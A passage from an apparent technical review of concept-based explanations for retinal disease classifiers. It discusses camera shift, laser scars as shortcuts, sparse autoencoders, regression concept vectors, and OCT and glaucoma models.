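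Tang's results also depend on the classifier. The boosted trees graded best on Canon photographs but lost much of their accuracy on Nikon ones, while a support vector machine using the same features at the same image size improved, so the features still contained useful information about the grade. More Nikon photographs than Canon ones were of inadequate quality (18.6% compared with 8.8%), mostly because they did not capture the required area of the retina. Tang acknowledges that the data can't separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality.

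Explanations can fail on a new camera even when the diagnosis stays accurate. Tang's retinopathy detection held steady, but the AUC for hemorrhages fell from 80.4% to 56.9%, close to chance, so explanations based on these hemorrhage predictions could become nearly useless. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for the Nikon result is wide (45.1–71.6%). Only about 16% of the patients had diabetes, so many of the hemorrhages may have had other causes.

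Comparisons between datasets also mix differences in cameras with differences in human grading. On the Indian APTOS photographs, Kazmi and colleagues' CvT network found every eye at grades 2 to 4 but also flagged about half of the others. This could happen if graders placed the boundary between grades 1 and 2 differently, or if image quality changed. Some of the test sets contained rotated, shifted or rescaled copies. These copies expanded one set from 45 photographs to 270, so its results come from far fewer than 270 independent eyes.

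Poor image quality can sometimes be a sign of disease rather than a shortcut. *From discarding to leveraging* notes that bleeding into the vitreous and the tissue that grows in proliferative disease can degrade a photograph. Blur may therefore result from grade 4 disease, but it can also come from a cataract or a badly focused camera. A model that treated all blur as evidence for grade 4 would do well on some datasets but raise false alarms in a clinic with many cataracts.

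### Laser scars

Laser scars are traces of treatment, not lesions caused by diabetes. In panretinal laser treatment, a doctor makes many small burns in the outer retina to stop new vessels from growing. The scars remain after those vessels have shrunk. Kim and colleagues found that the scars had a high score for grade 4, which makes sense because patients with these scars have usually had new vessels. But a model can assign grade 4 based on the scars without recognising new vessels or bleeding.

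Suppose a test set has 100 grade 4 eyes, of which 60 have laser scars. A model that recognises all the treated eyes but only 10 of the 40 untreated ones finds 70% of the grade 4 eyes. In a screening clinic where nobody has had treatment, the same model would find only 25% of them, and untreated patients with grade 4 disease are the ones who most need a referral.

Kazmi and colleagues note that some annotators prefer to leave out laser-treated eyes while others include them, so datasets may also differ in how they handle these eyes. Many grade 4 images in FGADR have no outlined neovascularization, and some of these may show treated eyes. If photographs with neovascularization often show laser scars too, a CAV for new vessels could partly represent the scars.

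No study appears to have measured how much laser scars affect retinopathy grades. The simplest check is to report accuracy separately for treated and untreated eyes. Researchers could also add scars to photographs of healthy eyes, with pasted patches of healthy retina as a control. Removing scars would be harder because they can cover much of the outer retina.

### Finding signs without a preset list

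Some methods look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. Yeh and colleagues treat each concept as a direction in the activations and search for the set that maximises the completeness score. They also favour concepts that differ from one another and closely match their top image patches. A person then looks at the patches and names the concept. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on artificial images, everyday photographs and text, but not on retinal images.

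The patches could be too large for small lesions. In one layer that Yeh and colleagues describe, each position draws on a square 164 pixels wide, which covers 54% of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. An ophthalmologist could hardly tell from a patch that size whether a concept was a microaneurysm or something else in the patch.

StylEx looks for generator settings that change a classifier's output. In the 2023 follow-up, it revealed previously unknown differences between the retinas of men and women. In photographs of the outside of the eye, it also linked predictions of low hemoglobin to eye makeup, which few doctors would have listed as a sign. The retinal tasks did not include retinopathy.

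Sparse autoencoders search the activations directly. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations *a* into a longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild the original:

z = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Dz + c

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

|a − â|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations *â*. The second penalises non-zero entries in *z*, so each image uses only a few of them. These entries are called features, and ideally each corresponds to one recognisable property.

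*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies this method to foundation models for CT and MRI scans. Ten features recovered 87.8% of the models' performance on downstream tasks. A language model judged whether the features matched single concepts, which is weaker evidence than a radiologist's assessment. No similar study of a retinal foundation model seems to have appeared by October 2026.

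For retinopathy, a researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on RETFound's activations for photographs from many cameras, then show an ophthalmologist the images that activate each feature most strongly. Some features might correspond to laser scars, blur or a camera's tint. To test whether the grade depends on one of them, the researcher would set that feature to zero, rebuild the activations and compute the grade again. Rare or tiny signs might have no feature of their own, because leaving them out would barely increase the error in the rebuilt activations.

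## Do concept explanations work for other retinal diseases and scans?

Concept explanations can be easier for other retinal diseases and scans than for diabetic retinopathy, because many of the concepts are larger structures, such as pockets of fluid, or features a program can measure, such as vessel width.

### What an OCT scan shows

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) resembles ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. It builds a three-dimensional image of the retina from a stack of cross-sections, with a resolution of about 5 micrometres. Fluid appears as dark pockets in or under the retina, and drusen appear as bumps beneath it. A fundus photograph is better for telling red lesions from yellow ones, but it can't show how much fluid has collected or how thick the retina is.

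Researchers can label fluid and drusen as present or absent, as they do with hemorrhages, or measure their volume. But every retina has a thickness, so there are no scans without it to serve as a comparison set for a CAV. A researcher has to choose a cutoff or use the measurement itself.

### Regression concept vectors

Regression concept vectors (RCVs) use a concept's measured value directly. In *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Graziani, Brown and colleagues (2019) applied them to this disease, which affects premature infants and can cause blindness. Its main warning sign is plus disease, in which the retinal vessels become abnormally wide and twisted. Doctors class the vessels as normal, pre-plus or plus, and plus disease usually needs prompt treatment.

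Early programs for this task measured vessel width and tortuosity and passed the results to simple classifiers, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Pediatric Ophthalmology* (2019). Tortuosity is the length of a vessel divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a vessel 11 millimetres long with ends 10 millimetres apart has a tortuosity of 1.1. Graziani and colleagues asked whether a deep network had learned these measurements without being given them.

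An RCV comes from a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations:

c(x) = v · f(x) + error

- *c*(*x*) is the measured value for image *x*, such as the median curvature of its vessels.
- *f*(*x*) is the list of activations in the chosen layer.
- *v* is the direction that makes the squared errors as small as possible. Dividing it by its length gives the RCV.

The directional derivative S(x) then follows as in TCAV. Instead of counting positive derivatives, Graziani and colleagues compute a bidirectional relevance score:

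Br = R² × μ / σ

- *R²* is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average value.
- *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives over the images of one class.

They divide the scores by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so the final scores lie between −1 and 1.

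Unlike the TCAV score, Br accounts for the size of the derivatives. The four photographs in the earlier TCAV example had derivatives of 1.1, −0.2, 0.22 and 0.4, which give a Br of about 0.49 before scaling if *R²* is 0.7. Changing the second derivative to −20 leaves the TCAV score at 0.75 but lowers Br to −0.31. However, Br grows without limit as the derivatives become equal, so it fails when only linear steps separate the layer from the output, because every photograph then has the same derivative.

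### What the vessel measurements showed

The network was an Inception-v1, trained on about 3,000 images and tested on 985, of which 817 were normal, 148 pre-plus and 20 plus. Its accuracy was 81.5%, slightly worse than the 82.9% from always predicting "normal". Its AUC was much better, at 97% for normal and 93% for plus. Most of its errors were normal eyes classed as pre-plus.

| Measurement | Br, normal images | Br, plus images |
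|---|---|---|
| Median curvature | −1 | 1 |
| Mean vessel width | −0.99 | 0.56 |
| Median tortuosity | about 0 | 0.56 |

The signs match medical expectations, since sharper curves and wider vessels count towards plus and against normal. But some vessel measurement was almost bound to matter, because the network received only maps of the vessels, not the photographs, and so couldn't use colour or hemorrhages directly. Graziani and colleagues also chose their six measurements from 143 candidates by how well they predicted the diagnosis in a separate classifier, so any direction that separates normal from plus eyes would partly align with these measurements.

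They conclude that tortuosity is relevant only for plus images, but the formula for Br allows another explanation. The regression could not predict tortuosity in normal images, so they set *R²* to zero, which makes Br zero however strongly the output responds. Normal vessels are fairly straight, so there may have been too little variation to find the direction. The scores for plus images are also uncertain because they are based on only 20 images.

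In a follow-up, *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) fitted the regressions to normal and plus images together. In the last layer they tested, *R²* rose to between 0.56 and 0.76, with 0.72 for median tortuosity. Part of this rise could come from the diagnosis alone. For example, if curvature averaged 4 in normal eyes and 8 in plus eyes, with a standard deviation of 2 in each of two equally large groups, a network that encoded only the diagnosis could predict curvature with an *R²* of 0.5. Graziani and colleagues stress that *R²* does not measure a concept's influence on the output.

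*SSplain* (2025) uses similar measurements to evaluate heatmaps for this disease. It checks whether a map ranks curved and wide vessels as most important, which again tests agreement with what doctors look for.

### Using the method for lesion counts

Researchers could use an RCV to test whether a grading model follows the hemorrhage criterion for grade 3, which requires more than 20 hemorrhages in every quadrant. The most suitable measurement is the smallest of the four quadrant counts. In the two-eye example, this is 21 for eye A and 12 for eye B. Researchers could fit one RCV to the smallest count and another to the total, then compare how the grade 3 score responds to each. The two counts usually rise together, so the example photographs would need to include enough eyes like B, with many hemorrhages but few in one quadrant.

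The derivatives could also show whether the model has learned the threshold. A model that follows the scale should respond strongly when the smallest count is near 20 and only weakly when it is near 5. A plot of the derivative against the count would show this difference, but a single score for the grade would not.

The 2020 study averaged each channel over the whole image before the regression. This raised *R²* for mean vessel width from 0.54 to 0.73 in one layer, but it also discards most of the information about position, so for hemorrhages it would be better to average within each quadrant. DDR and IDRiD together have 681 photographs with hemorrhages outlined separately, far more than the minimum of about 30 images that Graziani and colleagues suggest, but few of them may be close to the threshold.

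Like CAVs, RCVs can also mix lesions that tend to occur together.

### Referral from a map of tissues

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, put measurable structures inside the model. Their system refers patients on the basis of OCT scans in two stages:

1. A segmentation network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy layers, signs of disease and image artefacts.
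2. A classification network receives only this map. It recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only, and gives the probabilities of several diseases.

Specialists outlined tissues in only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. The segmentation network then mapped 14,884 other scans to train the classification network. The full system uses five copies of each network. In unclear areas, the five segmentation networks can produce different maps, which a doctor can compare.

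The system made the wrong recommendation for 55 of 997 test patients (5.5%), judged against their later medical records. When the experts saw only the scans, the two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When they also had a fundus photograph and clinical notes, five of the eight experts performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

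A network that went directly from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the tissue map caused no measurable loss of accuracy. It also made the system easier to adapt to another brand of scanner:

| Scanner | Training scans for the segmentation network | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 877 from the original scanner | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| New | 877 from the original scanner | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
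| New | The same 877 plus 152 from the new scanner | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

The classification network stayed the same. The new scanner changed how tissues looked but not what they meant for the patient, so only the first stage needed new examples. A concept bottleneck model for retinopathy could similarly be adapted to a new camera by retraining only its lesion predictor.

A tissue map contains far more information than a list of yes-or-no concepts. If a scan shows fluid, the map also records how much there is, where it lies and whether it has lifted the retina. In the two-eye example, a map of hemorrhages would preserve the difference between the quadrants, which a list of lesions loses. This extra detail may be why the OCT system matched an unrestricted network while the retinopathy bottlenecks on FGADR did not, although the OCT system also had much more training data.

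The map is less useful for explaining the final step. A second deep network interprets it, so a doctor who sees both fluid and drusen can't tell which led to the referral. In a bottleneck with a simple grade predictor, the doctor could see how much each lesion adds to a grade. One way to test the effect of fluid would be to relabel all of it as normal retina and run the second network again. This would avoid the smooth patches left by painting over a photograph, but the retina in the edited map would still be swollen, a problem similar to one found in counterfactual OCT images.

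Leakage is less of a concern than in a jointly trained bottleneck, because the segmentation network learned only from outlines and its training did not reward encoding the referral. But the classification network learned from automatic maps, so it could rely on consistent segmentation errors. De Fauw and colleagues also acknowledge that one label per point may omit information needed for other diseases, and suggest adding labels or continuous measurements.

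In *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, Lux, Berger and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that lists of biomarkers lose too much information. They grade diabetic retinopathy from OCT angiography, which shows the smallest retinal vessels without a dye injection. Their model represents each scan as a network of vessel segments, the areas between capillaries and the vessel-free zone at the fovea. Its AUC and those of the other image classifiers they tested levelled off at 84%.

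### Macular degeneration

Volume is a natural concept for macular degeneration, in which drusen accumulate and new vessels may later leak fluid under the retina. Like the ORBIT-AMD bottleneck, De Fauw and colleagues' system covers the disease. It identified urgent referrals with an AUC of 99.2%, and most of these were for leaking new vessels, often due to macular degeneration.

*Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* examined RET-CLIP using photographs of both eyes from AREDS, a large American study. RCVs could also extend this work. A first step towards testing whether a severity score relies on drusen area would be to fit an RCV to drusen area and measure how the score changes along it.

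### A glaucoma score made of ten rules

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. As nerve fibres die, the cup, a hollow at the centre of the optic disc, grows wider, so doctors look at the cup-to-disc ratio. *GlaKG* (2026) encodes this ratio and other signs as explicit rules, but it takes annotated signs as input. In *Auto-GlaKG*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) added a network that predicts the signs from a fundus photograph.

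The network estimates the cup-to-disc ratio and the probabilities of six other signs, such as thinning of the disc's rim. Ten fixed rules then add or subtract up to 3 points each, and a total of zero or more means glaucoma. In a simplified version with yes-or-no rules, an eye with a ratio of 0.75 (+3), a thin rim (+3) and the normal pattern of rim thickness around the disc (−2) scores 4. If the rim were not thin, the eye would score 1, which still means glaucoma. If instead the ratio were 0.45 (−3), it would score −2, which does not. A doctor can check by hand that the decision in this example depends on the ratio and not on the thinning.

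On 689 photographs, the rules reached an AUC of 95.1%, the same as an ordinary image classifier. They missed 13 glaucoma cases, compared with the classifier's 34, but raised 58 false alarms, compared with its 28. The three rules for the cup-to-disc ratio alone reached 95.3%, so the other six signs lengthened the explanation without improving the diagnosis.

The rules explain exactly how the score follows from the signs, but not how the network predicted each sign. This matters because the training labels came from AI-generated descriptions that closely follow the diagnosis. When Huang and colleagues applied the rules to the labels instead of the predictions, the AUC was 100%. Real clinical signs are unlikely to separate the groups so cleanly, so the network may have learned to predict the diagnosis itself rather than seven distinct signs.

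Replacing only the predicted cup-to-disc ratio with its label raised the average AUC from 95.3% to 99.5%. Huang and colleagues take this as a reason to prioritise better estimates of the ratio. The label may also have helped by revealing the diagnosis, a possibility they acknowledge when they call for expert measurements. Specialists can check for this by outlining the cup and disc and calculating the ratio independently.

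### Signs without an agreed definition

Some signs are hard to define or measure. In diabetic macular edema, the inner layers of the retina can lose their clear borders on OCT, a sign that helps doctors predict how well a patient will see. Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification* that identifying this disorganization by eye is prone to bias between observers. A network trained on one specialist's labels would learn that specialist's threshold, and a colleague who "corrected" its prediction might only be applying a different one. The disagreement over microaneurysms is similar, except that specialists agree on what a microaneurysm is.

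Experts on retinopathy of prematurity also disagree about where to place the boundaries between normal, pre-plus and plus disease. Coyner, Young and colleagues found in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis* that giving clinicians a continuous severity score can improve their diagnosis of plus disease. But the score does not show whether the vessels looked abnormal because of their curvature or their width.

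RCVs can separate these properties without a cutoff, but researchers still have to choose how to summarise each one. In the 2020 study, the last layer predicted the median tortuosity of an eye's vessels with an *R²* of 0.72 and the mean with an *R²* of 0.56. A few very twisted vessels can raise the mean while barely changing the median, so "tortuous vessels" could refer to a high mean or a high median.
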